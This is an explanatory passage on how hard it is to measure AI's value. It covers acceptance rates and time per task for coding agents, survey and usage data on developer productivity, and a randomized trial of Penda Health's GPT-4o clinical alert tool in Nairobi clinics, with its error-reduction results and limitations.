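### What acceptance means when an agent does the whole task

When a tool completes single lines, each suggestion requires a small, separate decision, but an agent may change dozens of files before anyone looks at the result. If a developer accepts 39 of an agent's 40 changes but the rejected one shows that the agent misunderstood the task, the acceptance rate is 97.5% and the work may be useless. A developer who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. Another might reject a first attempt, ask for a revision and get exactly what they wanted. Whether this counts as a rejection, an acceptance or both depends on how the software logs it.

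Developers also make the more important decision earlier, when they choose whether to give the agent a task at all. An acceptance rate doesn't reflect this choice, because it covers only tasks they have already handed over.

Time per task is also harder to measure. Some developers told METR that they worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long either task had taken. Others took on different kinds of task when they had AI, or said that the quality of the finished work differed, for example in the code itself or in how many tests they wrote. Measuring only time per task misses any improvement in quality.

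Accepting AI code can also save one person time while creating more work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites usage data from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per batch of changes had all grown several times faster than their output. The data come from ordinary work without random assignment, so other changes at the same companies may explain part of the trend.

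Survey results are more favorable. In a May survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, on average, in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far off developers' estimates had been in the first trial. An early look at some respondents' work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

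### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

When Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, found that its clinicians often ignored good advice, it set out to change that. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's tool, AI Consult, in 39,849 patient visits. The tool used GPT-4o to check each patient's record automatically as the clinician filled it in, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to open and acknowledge a red alert but could then leave their decision unchanged.

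Penda randomly divided the clinicians at each of 15 clinics into two groups. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The tool also ran invisibly for the second group, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

Penda measured how clinicians responded using the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. At the start, this rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups. Clinicians with the tool were mostly not seeing its alerts or not acting on them, although Penda judged the alerts to be generally good.

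Penda made the tool faster and more reliable, and in March 2025 it began what the researchers call active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how the tool had helped them, and they coached others every week. Penda also told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how those compared with their peers' rates. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

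A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | First month | After active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
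| Tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49% in the second period. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up questions.

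Random assignment gives good reason to believe the tool reduced the errors doctors could find in the records. But those doctors saw only the records, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in what they did. Errors in the patient's history fell the most, and writing down more details is much of the task there. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

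The evidence that active deployment increased the benefit is weaker. Every clinician with the tool got the coaching at about the same time, so there was no comparison group with the tool but without the coaching. The software had also become faster by then, and clinicians had had a month to get used to it. The increase might also be due to chance. A rough comparison of the earlier and later reductions gives a p-value of about 0.07 for treatment errors and about 0.18 for diagnosis errors. The reduction in test-ordering errors became slightly smaller.

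The left-in-red rate can fall for reasons other than clinicians accepting more alerts. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, so they were also learning to avoid alerts. And clinicians who know that their employer is ranking them may change a record just to clear the alert. That could do harm when the alert is wrong, and the alerts varied in quality. Treatment errors occurred in 68% of visits whose last treatment signal was red and 34% of those where it was green. For tests, the color had no clear relationship with errors.

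Penda could have learned more by randomly choosing which of the clinicians with the tool would get coaching. If the coached clinicians had then resolved more alerts and made fewer errors, this would have shown that coaching helped, but not necessarily that responding to more alerts was the reason. Penda's training sessions reviewed real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care, and the medicine clinicians learned from those cases could have reduced their errors on its own.
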